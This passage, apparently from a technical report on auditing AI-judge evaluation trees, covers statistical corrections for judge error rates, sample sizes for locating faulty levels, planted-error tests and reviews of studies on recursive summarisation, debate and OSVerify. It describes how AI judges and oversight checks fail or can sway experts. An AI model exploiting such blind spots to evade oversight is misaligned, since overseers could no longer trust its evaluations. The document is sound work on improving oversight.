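In one of their settings, the limit on the failure rate is 25%, the judge marks 10,000 answers and people mark 100. Suppose that 25 of those 100 are failures, and that the judge flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the sound answers. The formula gives 27.5%, and subtracting 5.4 points for uncertainty, at a 5% risk of passing a bad system, leaves 22.1%. The system therefore passes only if the judge flags at most 22.1% of its answers, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 17.2%. The 100 human marks alone would have passed a system with a measured failure rate of 17.9%, so adding the 10,000 AI verdicts makes the test slightly harder to pass. With a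 judge that flags 95% of failures and 5% of sound answers, the threshold corresponds to a failure rate of about 21%, so the AI verdicts make the test easier to pass.

The test must allow for uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates, because treating them as exact would pass unsafe systems too often. Feng and colleagues tried the method on toxic comments, hate speech and harmful chatbot replies, and found that every practical method fell well short of a test given the judge's true error rates. Variants of prediction-powered inference passed safe systems more often than Feng and colleagues' own test did. They accept this loss because explicit error rates help a developer choose which judge to use.

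Like other approximations based on the normal curve, the formula understates the uncertainty when a small sample contains no errors, for instance if the judge flags all 25 failures. Lee and colleagues avoid this in their confidence interval by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each estimated rate. In their simulations, with 1,000 AI verdicts and 200 human ones, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected AI intervals almost never did. On Chatbot Arena, however, the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate most chatbots of similar quality.

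### When a correction meets a different kind of work

Because human samples are expensive, evaluators may want to measure a judge once and reuse the correction. For prediction-powered inference, this assumes that the average gap between human and AI marks stays the same. For error-rate correction, it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose, as before, that a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. On old work, 75% of the answers were right and the judge accepted 75%, so the measured gap is zero. On new work, only 50% are right but the judge accepts 60%. Prediction-powered inference adds the old gap of zero and reports 60%. Error-rate correction gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%, which is correct.

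For this reason, Lee and colleagues recommend using the judge's error rates when the labelled sample and the new work contain different shares of right answers. This assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on both. Ameur and colleagues show how that assumption can fail when the judge marks AI agents by reading their trajectories, the records of every action and tool call. A long trajectory may be harder to judge than a short one, so the judge's average error rates can differ between agents that produce different trajectories, even if the agent's identity is hidden from it.

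They derive the size of the resulting mistake. Let s be the share of successes that the judge accepts and t the share of failures that it rejects, both measured on the old trajectories, and let s′ and t′ be the same shares for the new agent. The corrected success rate is off by

[θ(s′ − s) + (1 − θ)(t − t′)] / (s + t − 1).

Suppose that the evaluator measured the judge on short trajectories, where it accepted 85% of successes and rejected 90% of failures. A new agent succeeds on 60% of long trajectories, but the judge accepts only 40% of those successes. By the formula, the error in the agent's corrected score is 0.6 × (0.40 − 0.85) / 0.75, or −36 points, so the corrected score is 24%. Taking the majority vote of several runs of the judge makes this worse, because a majority of three runs accepts only 35% of successes.

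The drop in this example is no larger than some reported ones. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent trajectories with expert labels, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of trajectories and 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues took these figures from an earlier analysis without rerunning it, and they note that length may not be the cause of the drop.

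Their own test was a partly simulated contest between four agents. They corrected every agent's score with the same pair of error rates, using the exact rates for the calibration data. Still, the worst agent's score was off by 24.5 points on average, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 1.6% of the time, and the method never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random human audits of each agent's own work, the bias stayed below 0.3 points and the intervals contained the true score about 94% to 95% of the time.

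Measuring the judge separately for each kind of trajectory is an obvious alternative, but it needs a lot of data. In another simulation, they sorted trajectories into 48 kinds by length, task and tool use. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new work was of a kind with enough labels, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels it was still 7.7 points. A random audit of 12% of the new work had an error of about 2 points. The paper doesn't report how much new work there was, so this doesn't show which approach takes fewer labels. (It also discloses that an AI model drafted or edited its text and proofs, which the researchers then checked.)

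### Single verdicts and nested ones

Each multiple-choice answer, comment or chatbot reply in these experiments received one verdict, and no other verdict relied on it. Kim's framework covers only single-turn tasks of this sort. Even the agent trajectories received one verdict each.

A correct average is not enough to audit a tree. In the 200-answer sample, the judge gave 18 wrong verdicts (9%), but the 10 false acceptances and 8 false rejections almost cancelled out, so the average needed a correction of only one point. The bound on wrong final verdicts in a tree depends on the 9% error rate, which the human sample gives directly. Using the one-point gap instead would make the bound much too low. Neither correction changes any individual verdict.

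A developer could correct the average at the top of the tree, which is the share of reports that pass. That requires experts to judge whole reports from scratch, and if the AI judges are no more reliable than the system that wrote the reports, the correction at best halves the number of reports the experts have to read. Correcting lower levels is difficult because error rates can change. The section judge takes claim verdicts as input, so after the developer replaces the claim judge, it receives a different mix of right and wrong verdicts, much as a judge of agents receives different trajectories, and its old error rates may no longer apply. None of these studies measured how far such a change affects the levels above.

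Prediction-powered inference could also estimate the number of local errors per tree. A second AI judge would predict which nodes contain local errors, and experts would do local checks on a random sample of nodes to correct the average of its predictions. This would probably reduce the number of expert checks only modestly. If 0.3% of nodes contain local errors, and the second judge catches all of them but also flags 1% of the sound nodes, more than three-quarters of its flags are false alarms. With uniform sampling, the method would then cut the number of expert checks by at most 23%.

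## Finding the level at which evaluation goes wrong

An audit that bounds the share of wrong final verdicts can treat all nodes alike. A developer who wants to repair the evaluation also needs to know which level produces the errors, and that takes many more checks. Telling a level with a 1% local error rate from one with 3% takes about 770 expert checks at each. Even then, a level with a high error rate isn't necessarily working badly, because its wrong verdicts may come from errors at lower levels or its questions may be harder.

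### Comparing two levels

Suppose experts do local checks on n claim verdicts and n section verdicts and find error shares p₁ and p₂. The usual test divides the difference by the standard error it would have if both levels had the same rate:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄) / n),

where p̄ is the average of the two shares. At the 5% significance level, the test reports a difference when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the levels are equally good, this happens about 5% of the time. The power of the test is the chance that it reports a difference that really exists. For 80% power, each level needs

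n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

checks. With true rates of 1% and 3%, this gives (0.388 + 0.166)² / 0.0004, or about 770. The experts would expect to find about 8 errors at one level and 23 at the other. Such small counts strain the approximation behind the formula, and Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on it, needs about 870.

| True local error rates | Checks at each level |
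|---|---|
| 0.2% and 0.5% | 6,080 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 |
| 1% and 3% | 770 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 1% and 10% | 100 |

The top row uses the rates assumed earlier for claims and sections. At those rates, the test would need more section checks than the 5,000 sections that exist. At the faster checking times, 770 checks take 128 hours for claims, 770 hours for sections and 6,160 hours for final verdicts.

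An audit designed only to support the bound will therefore rarely find the faulty level. The uniform sample of 1,092 nodes contains about 35 final verdicts. If 3% of all final verdicts had a local error, the 35 checks would find no errors 34% of the time. A small number of checks can reliably detect only large failures, such as a level that is wrong on one node in ten.

### Many levels, many false alarms

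With three levels there are three pairs to compare, and with ten levels there are 45. If all the levels have the same error rate and the auditor tests every pair at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 12% for three levels and 63% for ten.

Bonferroni's correction, the simplest remedy, divides the 5% among the tests. For the 1% and 3% rates, this raises the number of checks at each level from 770 to about 1,020 with three levels and 1,650 with ten. In the example tree, 1,020 checks would mean judging every final verdict. Holm's method is a little less strict. With ten levels, it compares the smallest of the 45 p-values with 5%/45, the next with 5%/44, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

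Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) show in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* how much correcting for multiple tests can matter. They compared AI judges from two families, one in four sizes and one in four successive releases, and ran 18 tests between neighbouring models. Even if no model differed from its neighbour, 18 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about 60% of the time. After Holm's correction, only two differences remained significant, both between the smallest model and the next size up.

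It may take fewer expert checks to use one sample to pick the level that looks worst and a fresh sample to test only that level. The second sample has to be fresh because the chosen level looks worst partly by chance. For example, if all ten levels have a 1% error rate and experts check 300 nodes at each, then more often than not at least one level will show six or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 2%.

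### Errors made at a level and errors from below

Local checks are one way to isolate the errors made at a level. A rerun of the AI judge with corrected inputs tests the step more directly:

1. Experts judge a random sample of sections from scratch, including the five claims in each.
2. The developer runs the AI section judge on each section with the AI's own claim verdicts.
3. The developer runs it again with the experts' claim verdicts in their place.
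4. The auditor compares both results with the experts' verdict on the section.

Here is an invented result for 400 sections.

| | Right with corrected claims | Wrong with corrected claims |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the AI's claims | 364 | 4 |
| Wrong with the AI's claims | 24 | 8 |

The section judge was wrong on 32 of 400 sections, or 8%, when it used the AI's claim verdicts. Correcting those verdicts fixed 24 of the 32, so those errors came from the claim level. The other 8 stayed wrong, and 4 sections that had been right became wrong, because an incorrect claim verdict had been offsetting a mistake by the section judge. The section judge's local error rate is therefore 12 in 400, or 3%.

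McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues also used, uses only the 28 sections where the correction changed whether the verdict was right. If the correction were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 4 would occur about 0.02% of the time.

The developer should rerun step 2 even if the original section verdicts were saved, because an AI judge can give different answers to the same question. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, errors in repeated votes by the same judge had a correlation of only 0.66 to 0.71 for one family of models. Without a fresh run on the old inputs, the auditor would attribute some of these random changes to the corrected claims.

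The method takes many expert hours near the top of the tree. Correcting the inputs for one section and judging it takes 1 hour 50 minutes at the faster times, so 400 sections take about 730 hours. For a final verdict, experts must judge the whole report, which takes about 17 hours. A whole-tree audit already produces these corrections, so a developer who has done one can run the comparison at every level with little more than extra computation.

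No published study appears to have run this test on an evaluation tree. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It examined the full working records of AI research agents and used a language model to label planned actions that made sense in themselves but relied on an earlier false claim. In the five systems whose plans were visible, these made up 0.2% to 1.8% of actions. The label records that an action depended on a false claim, but not whether the agent would have acted differently with a true one, which is what a rerun tests.

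Readers are also less reliable at tracing a fault to a step than at noticing the fault. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an AI judge and human annotators agreed on whether a response met a criterion in 89.3% of 664 cases. When both named the reasoning step a criterion belonged to, they named the same one only 80.7% of the time.

### When one level has harder questions

The raw local error rates are the right figures for bounding wrong final verdicts, because an error on a hard question does as much damage as one on an easy question. But these rates are a poor guide to which judge to replace.

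Suppose the same AI judge evaluates both claims and sections, and at both levels it is wrong on 0.5% of easy questions and 4% of hard ones. If 10% of claims and 60% of sections are hard, its error rate is 0.85% on claims and 2.6% on sections. The section rate is about three times as high, although the judge is equally accurate at both levels on questions of the same difficulty. Replacing the section judge's instructions would therefore probably achieve little, and the developer might do better to split sections into easier questions.

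Accuracy often varies with subject matter. The claim checker that Zhan and colleagues built was right on 95.2% of a set of claims about Wikipedia topics and 87.3% of a set of scientific claims. Agreement between judges can also vary with the quality of the work. *Autorubric* (2026) measures agreement between two AI judges on 931 criteria for each of three research systems, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for the clearly weakest system and 0.40 for the best one. On the most important criteria for the best system, it was 0.31. A level that mostly receives good work may therefore look worse than one that receives poor work.

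Experts also agree more at some levels than at others. *ProCARE* (2026), on a system that automates clinical studies, reports the reliability of its expert panel at four stages: 0.84 for the study specification, 0.79 for charts, 0.77 for the written report and 0.76 for code. These figures are hard to compare because the one for code uses a different statistic and the confidence intervals overlap widely. But where experts disagree, an audit records errors even if the AI judge is as good as any of them.

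One remedy is to have someone rate each sampled question's difficulty before seeing any verdict, then compare levels only on questions of similar difficulty.

### Planted errors

An auditor can also plant errors in the sample, by adding nodes with deliberately wrong verdicts, and count how many the experts catch. Suppose experts find errors in 2% of claims and 2% of final verdicts, and never object to a sound verdict. If they catch 90% of the planted errors among claims but only 40% among final verdicts, the true error rates are about 2.2% and 5%. The two levels looked equally good because the experts missed most of the errors in final verdicts. If experts also object to some sound verdicts, the error-rate correction for AI judges can be applied to the experts too.

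Huang and colleagues tested their specialists this way only on claims, using hidden ones whose answers the researchers knew. Testing experts at every level takes a lot of expert time. Checking 50 planted errors among final verdicts takes 400 hours, and if experts catch 40 of them, the true catch rate could still be anywhere between 66% and 90%.

The sample also needs sound nodes with known answers, because an expert or AI judge that rejects everything would catch every planted error. Zhan and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested the agents themselves. They changed one condition in each of 25 solvable questions so that no answer existed. An agent from Salesforce correctly reported no answer for 80% of the changed questions, the highest score of the six agents, but got none of the 25 original questions right.

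Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, which would make the catch rate too high and the corrected error rate too low. Using real errors that experts confirmed in earlier audits should reduce this problem.

Planting errors can also show how often a wrong claim verdict changes the final verdict. A developer can take a report that experts have found sound throughout, change one claim verdict to "false", and rerun every step above it. The report will always fail under a programmed pass rule, but a language model that combines the verdicts may sometimes override the planted one, so the developer can measure the share of final verdicts that change. This takes no further expert time.

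### Five steps multiplied into one correction

Auditors have already measured errors in AI pipelines step by step. In *Governance by Evidence*, Veskoukis and Kalles (2025) studied how often published research on decision trees, a common machine-learning method, uses data that privacy laws regulate. AI models searched the records of 19,405 papers in five steps and produced 2,329 pairs, each linking an input variable, such as a diagnosis, to a law that covers it. A human reviewer who couldn't see the AI labels checked a sample of 1,000 records.

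| Step | What the reviewer confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The paper is about decision trees | 94.1% |
| 2 | The paper belongs to the assigned industry | 92.3% |
| 3 | The extracted variables are inputs to a decision tree | 76.0% |
| 4 | The variable belongs to the assigned category of data | 80.0% |
| 5 | The law covers the variable | 78.6% |
| All | Product of the five shares | 41.5% |

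Veskoukis and Kalles multiplied the 2,329 pairs by 0.415 and reported about 967. They justified this with the chain rule of probability, under which the chance that all five steps are right equals the chance that step 1 is right, times the chance that step 2 is right given that step 1 was, and so on. The rule is correct, but each chance must be measured on the pairs that reached the end, given that the earlier steps were right. They used figures from each step separately.

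The difference can be large. The 94.1% describes the 8,386 papers that passed step 1, but only 596 of these passed step 3. A paper unrelated to decision trees is presumably less likely to contain a variable that looks like an input to one. If such papers were half as likely to survive, 97% of the papers left at the end would be relevant. Multiplying by 94.1% would then count errors that later steps had already removed. A wrong category at step 4 may also do no harm, since a broad law such as the EU's GDPR covers many categories. Both effects make 0.415 too low. The step 3 figure could make it too high or too low, because that figure is calculated over papers rather than pairs, and a paper with many variables contributes many pairs.

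Even if all five shares applied to the final pairs, they wouldn't determine how many pairs are right at every step. If the errors never overlap, they add up to 79%, and only 21% of the pairs are right. If the errors overlap as much as possible, 76% of the pairs are right, which is the share for the weakest step. The number of correct pairs could therefore be anywhere from about 490 to 1,770, and it is 967 only if the steps fail independently.

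The sample was also much smaller than it looks, because the 1,000 records were drawn before step 1 and most of them dropped out before this comparison. The weighted counts in the paper imply that the 76.0% is based on about 25 audited papers, of which 19 were confirmed. The exact 95% interval for 19 out of 25 runs from 55% to 91%, which alone would move the multiplier between 0.30 and 0.50. The 3-point margin of error that Veskoukis and Kalles calculate applies to the full 1,000. An audit meant to compare steps should draw a separate sample from the items that reach each step.

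A reviewer could have estimated the total more simply by drawing 200 of the 2,329 pairs at random and judging each from scratch, like a subtree check at the top of a tree. That would have given the share of correct pairs to within about 7 percentage points, without assuming anything about how the steps are related.

The step figures are still useful for deciding what to repair, but raw agreement can mislead. The AI and the reviewer agreed on 94.5% of papers at step 3 and 89.9% at step 2, which makes step 3 look better. But the AI rejected 87% of papers at step 3, usually rightly, so the agreement rate shows little about how often it was wrong when it accepted one. It also missed about 27% of the papers that the reviewer considered valid, and the multiplier does not correct for these misses.

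### Revising the checker until reviewers stop objecting

Zhan and colleagues used a human audit to improve their evaluator. Two annotators reviewed the records of 20 research tasks, about 8,800 small units in all, spending 10 to 20 seconds on each unit. They checked whether the evaluator had read the agent's record correctly, split it into suitable units, judged the agent's actions correctly, and labelled errors as inherited only when they depended on an earlier error. The researchers then revised the evaluator's instructions. Over three rounds, the share of units with a discrepancy fell from 71% to about 46% and then to about 4%.

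This is good evidence that the early evaluator was bad and that the revisions fixed many of its faults on these tasks, but weak evidence that the final evaluator's error rate on other tasks is 4%. The annotations guided the revisions, and the paper reports no final round on fresh records, so the instructions may fit these 20 tasks better than new ones. The annotators also checked the evaluator's output rather than judging blind. Each round has a single percentage covering all four kinds of check, so readers can't tell from it which part of the evaluator improved.

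The 4% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's rating scale. The evaluator earned the top rating, which allows at most five minor discrepancies per task, but 4% of the about 440 units in each task is about 18.

In an audit of a tree, the developer could revise the judges using one set of reports and then have experts check a random sample from another set, because a level that was repaired on the audited reports may still fail on others.

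### Rubric trees at the leaves and at the top

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the largest sets of evaluation trees. An AI agent tries to reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch, and an AI judge grades the attempt against a rubric tree that the researchers wrote with one of that paper's authors. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The judge passes or fails each leaf, and each node above gets the weighted average of the scores beneath it.

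To test the judge, the researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand, leaf by leaf. The judge they chose had an average F1 score of 0.83 and an accuracy of 83%. It did best on leaves that compare results with those in the paper (0.94), less well on those about whether code ran (0.82), and worst on those about whether the code is correct (0.72). The leaves are all at the bottom of a tree, so sorting an audit by level alone would have hidden this difference.

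These figures don't determine the error in the total score. If all leaves have equal weight, a judge that is wrong on 17% of them could shift the score by up to 17 points, or not at all if its mistakes cancel. The best agent in the main experiment scored 21.0%, and a judge like the one in Lee and colleagues' example, which accepts wrong answers more often than it rejects right ones, would overstate scores that low.

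In a side experiment on cheaper grading, Starace and colleagues compare the judge's total score with a human's for a single attempt. The judge graded whole branches at once below a certain depth, which cut the cost tenfold and barely changed that attempt's score. They call the result preliminary and mention other cases where the method worked badly.

Newer studies have added more checks of leaves and some indirect evidence about totals. In *SA-Bench* (2026), an AI judge scores how faithfully generated code implements each claim in a paper, on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. Its scores matched a manual check for about 87% of 200 randomly chosen claims. The disagreements were concentrated in one type of claim, where it is hard to tell an incomplete mechanism from a missing one. If each disagreement was one step (0.25), the average score would be off by at most about 0.03.

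*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compares total rubric scores with a programmed check of the final answer. Four AI judges gave similar totals, with an average correlation of 0.93. But runs that failed the final check averaged 45.8% on the rubric, against 72.2% for runs that passed, and the link between score and success was modest. The rubric scores measured partial progress, so a developer who used them to decide which runs pass could accept many failed runs.

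Agreement between AI judges is therefore weak evidence that a level is sound. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubric wording made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives an example of a leaf that looked secure but was wrong. An expert objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this point, and the AI judge confidently gave the paper good marks on both because it did include a comparison with earlier work.

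*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) found that a judge with a rubric for each task ranked whole attempts more like humans did than a judge with one general instruction. The rubric judge still disagreed with the humans on several tasks. Rankings also can't show whether the scores are too high or too low.

Studies of the combining step have reached different results. *From Structure to Validity* kept every leaf verdict fixed, changed only how the scores were combined, and found that neither a tree nor a special weighting scheme was consistently better than a flat list. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* reports closer agreement with the reference scores than weighted averaging on all four datasets where the judge scored single responses. The difference may arise because its graphs can include gates, where one failed criterion limits the whole score, which an average can't reproduce.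 A developer looking for the faulty level should probably start with the leaves if the tree only averages scores, but a tree with gates also needs an audit of its combining rules.

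## Experiments comparing checks of parts with checks of the whole

An audit of sampled steps is useful only if the quality of the steps is evidence of the quality of the final result. Several experiments have measured both. In the largest, people rated AI summaries of entire books lower than any of the steps that produced them. In others, judges did better on a narrow question than on a whole piece of work, but they often overlooked omissions. None of these experiments used a random sample of steps to bound the error of final verdicts, so they test only some of the assumptions behind such a bound.

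### A tree of summaries for each book

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, with feedback from people who had not read them. A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. It then summarised 10 to 13 of those summaries together, and repeated this until one summary was left. The average book had about 200 passage summaries and 20 summaries on the next level, and there were usually four levels in all. Only the passage summaries were written from the book's own text, although for every summary the model was also given earlier summaries from the same level.

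People gave feedback on single nodes by writing a summary, choosing the better of two, or rating one from 1 to 7. At first they worked only on the opening passages of each book. Later, the researchers picked a level at random and then a node at random on that level. In a tree with four levels, this rule picks the final summary a quarter of the time and any particular leaf about once in 800 draws, although leaves make up almost 90% of the nodes. An audit that sampled this way would have to weight its results to correct for this.

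People did only local checks, comparing the summary at each node with its direct input, which was either a passage of the book or the summaries beneath it. The researchers considered letting people go back to the book when the input was confusing or contradictory, which they thought might limit the build-up of errors. They decided against it because their models could read only short texts and because it would have made the work harder for people.

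Reading a passage and comparing two summaries of it took about four minutes. At that speed, checking all 200 leaves would take about 13 hours, while reading a whole book took the labelers a little over 12. As with the research reports, checking small steps saves time only if people check a sample of them.

### What readers of the whole book thought

To test the final summaries, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent for the models to have seen in training. Two people read each book and wrote their own summaries, then rated each other's summaries and the models'. The reading took at least 960 hours. The equivalent in an evaluation tree would be a subtree check of 40 final verdicts.

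The best model's summaries were on average much worse than those people wrote, though just over 5% received 6 out of 7 and just over 15% received 5 out of 7. Full-book summaries also received significantly lower ratings than any of the smaller tasks, including the last step, in which the model condensed a handful of summaries into one. The model could do that step well and still produce a poor summary of the book.

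Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to errors accumulating from level to level. Adding up local error rates would account for that, but not for losses that don't appear in local checks. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for "their hand". The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. Someone who checked the summary against the passage alone could easily accept it. The researchers also describe themes, such as growing resentment, that build up through many details, each too minor to include in the summary of its chapter. The book's main theme can therefore disappear even when every leaf is a fair summary.

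One of their side experiments suggests that much depends on what the model is asked at each node. The researchers checked by hand whether the final summary was enough to answer questions about books and film scripts. With ordinary summaries, 10 of 100 questions could be answered correctly. When they gave the model the question at every node, so that it could keep whatever was relevant, the number rose to 29. The sample was small and the researchers graded it themselves, but the same model worked at every node in both cases, so at least some of the loss came from the splitting.

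The study also shows that local checks depend more on the levels beneath them than their definition suggests. People agreed less with one another about a summary when they found its input less coherent, and extra training on the leaves generally led to better ratings one level up. An expert who takes the lower verdicts as given may still find a step hard to judge because those verdicts are confused, so an audit could attribute a problem to one level when it began at a lower one.

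The study can't directly test the bound on final verdicts, because ratings from 1 to 7 don't give a rate of wrong verdicts. Even people who had read the full books disagreed about which of two model summaries was better in about one case in five. But someone who had sampled nodes and averaged their ratings would have thought better of the system than those readers did.

The results may also depend on the kind of book. Only six of the 40 books were nonfiction, and their summaries ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating. An audit of a mixed collection could miss a difference of this size unless it treated fiction and nonfiction as separate strata.

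### Judging an argument one step at a time

When OpenAI did this work, it was an open question whether ordinary tasks could be split up at all. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on this question by the research organisation Ought. Owain Evans, a researcher there, announced it as a study with human participants and no machine learning, meant to show whether methods like iterated amplification and debate were viable.

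Ought (2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% confident was true or at least 90% confident was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims to support it and short quotes to support each subclaim. A second expert chose quotes to undermine each step. Other participants judged single steps without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Some saw quotes and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others had to assume that all the subclaims were true and estimate how likely the main claim was to be true, which is a local check.

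A claim passed only if the judges thought every step was likely to be valid. Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with an average of 4.2 steps each. Several people judged each step, and Ought varied both how it combined their estimates and how high the combined estimate had to be for a step to pass.

| What the judges saw | False claims rejected | True claims accepted |
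|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 26 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| The claim and quotes | 24 of 26 | 9 of 25 |
| Single steps of the full argument | 24 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| Single steps, with a different pass rule | 16 of 25 | 12 of 24 |

For the first three rows, Ought looked at the results and then chose the pass rule that worked best. In the third, a step passed if even its most sceptical judges put it above about 23%, and only one false claim got through. With a sample of 25, though, the exact upper limit on the share of false claims that would get through is about 18%, and the true figure is likely to be worse because Ought chose the rule afterwards.

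Under the more natural rule in the last row, a step passes if the 25th percentile of its judges' estimates is above 50%. The judges then rejected 64% of the false claims and 50% of the true ones, which is barely better than rejecting claims at random. Estimates for the same step varied widely between judges, who tended to believe what they read. Even for claims that experts had written to be false, most steps had an average estimate above 50%.

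Still, judging steps provided some information. People who saw only the claim guessed correctly for 20 of the 51 claims in the full set, no better than chance. Ought found that nine arguments for false claims had at least one step with a combined estimate below 25%, compared with one argument for a true claim. The experiment was too small to show whether a full argument worked better than a claim with quotes.

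Ought also examined the nine false claims that passed under the last rule. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. For example, one argument claimed that a reviewer was glad that a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but none established that the politics were what excited him. He was in fact pleased about the film's artistic take on history. The expert who had to rebut the argument could only quote the review, so they could not point out that evidence was missing.

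Other arguments misled judges by leaving out context. A quote calling a film's activists "rich kids" seemed to support the claim that they were at high school, but the rest of the review suggested they were older. An expert auditor with access to the source would be more likely to notice this. Missing evidence is more worrying because it can go unnoticed even when every quote is accurate and in context. An expert doing a local check above the leaves should therefore write down what the larger claim requires before reading the smaller ones.

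The test also rejected 12 true claims, and mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed substantially to eight of the rejections. Sometimes the evidence was spread too thinly for a short quote. In one film review, the reviewer's approval came through only in a long description of scenes. Under a strict rule, a sound report can fail this way even though nobody has made a false statement.

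*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) describes a similar limit. People who could see only part of a text answered questions about it, and reading arguments and counter-arguments did not help them.

### One proposed error or the whole solution

More recent studies often use tasks where someone already knows whether the whole is right, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. Researchers can then compare parts and wholes on hundreds of items without reading everything.

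Nie and colleagues use such problems to test a method called OSVerify, which reduces the number of invalid solutions that experts have to read. It has three steps:

1. An AI model, acting as proposer, splits a solution into two parts and usually splits each part again. It looks for errors in the whole solution and in every part, with the complete solution always in view.
2. The same model, now acting as validator, receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution, and it does this 16 times.
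3. The solution's score is the share of "serious" votes for its worst proposed error. Solutions with a high score are rejected, and experts review the rest.

The method assumes that checking a suspected error is easier than finding one. *When does debate help a weak judge?* makes a similar argument for debate, where a critic can reduce a large question to a smaller one that the judge can check.

Nie and colleagues tested the idea with the model gpt-oss-120b on 94 solutions to research-level mathematics problems. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged single proposed errors.

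The two figures measure different things. The correct answers came from human labels for whole solutions, but from another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, for proposed errors. The 0.90 therefore shows how well one model's judgements match another's, and if both models misjudge the same errors, 0.90 is too high. The two tests also used different items, since a solution can have several proposed errors or none.

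The results for rejecting whole solutions are better evidence because they depend on labels for the solutions themselves. The table shows results when each method was allowed to wrongly reject at most 5% of valid solutions. The comparison method, voting, asks the same model 16 times whether the entire solution is valid.

| Set of solutions | Invalid solutions rejected by voting | Invalid solutions rejected by OSVerify | Fewer invalid solutions for experts |
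|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition (108) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 52% |
| Hard2Verify (200) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 50% |
| Research-level problems (94) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 34% |

The last column averages about 46%, which is the headline result for gpt-oss-120b. With gpt-5-mini, the other model tested, the savings work out to 59%, 16% and 30%, or about 35% on average. Nie and colleagues chose fairly weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the AI system doing the checking.

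The savings matter most when valid solutions are rare. If 5% of the solutions to research-level problems were valid, the paper's formula implies that experts would read about 13.8 solutions for every valid one they find after voting, and about 9.4 after OSVerify. Most of the solutions that reach the experts would still be wrong in both cases.

Checking the whole solution more times didn't close the gap. On the Putnam problems, quadrupling the votes from 16 to 64 changed the share of invalid solutions rejected from 41.4% to 39.7%. Splitting the solution into parts helped, although most of the gain came from the first two rounds.

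These results are a little optimistic because the researchers chose each rejection threshold on the same solutions they used for the test. They repeated the Putnam test with thresholds set on 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify still did better than voting, rejecting 45 of 58 invalid solutions and wrongly rejecting 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected none of either. However, 2 wrong rejections in 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%, so the experiment doesn't show that OSVerify wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of valid solutions.

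### Which nodes to show an expert

These results suggest giving experts specific suspected errors to check. In the example of the 1,000 reports, a model could go through each tree and flag likely errors, and experts could check those nodes first, with the whole report and its sources at hand. Nie and colleagues keep the full solution in view at every step because checks of isolated pieces can raise false alarms. They also let the proposer object that a solution is incomplete only when it is looking at the whole solution, since a fragment always looks incomplete. An audit can likewise ask about missing questions only at the section and final verdicts, not at the claims.

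However, the evidence for narrow questions comes from an AI model. Experts might gain less from narrow questions, because they may already be good at finding errors, or more, because reading a long solution tires them. The study didn't measure either effect.

An audit that checked only the errors a proposer suspects would also miss real errors. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify rejected about 85% of the invalid solutions, and training the validator further didn't raise this rate because the proposer had found nothing serious in the rest. The audit therefore still needs a random sample of the nodes the proposer didn't flag.

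Naming the error also breaks the rule that experts work without AI assistance. To address this, the expert could judge the node unaided and record a verdict before seeing the suspected error. The first verdict goes into the estimate of the error rate. Any change of mind shows how much the expert missed, or how easily the model can sway an expert who was right.

### When every step passes and the whole fails

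Hard2Verify also allows a direct comparison between expert checks of steps and the validity of whole solutions. Specialists with PhD-level training had labelled 1,860 steps in its 200 solutions, and the 42 solutions whose steps were all labelled correct counted as valid. Nie and colleagues re-examined all 200 and found that five of the 42 were invalid, which a human expert confirmed.

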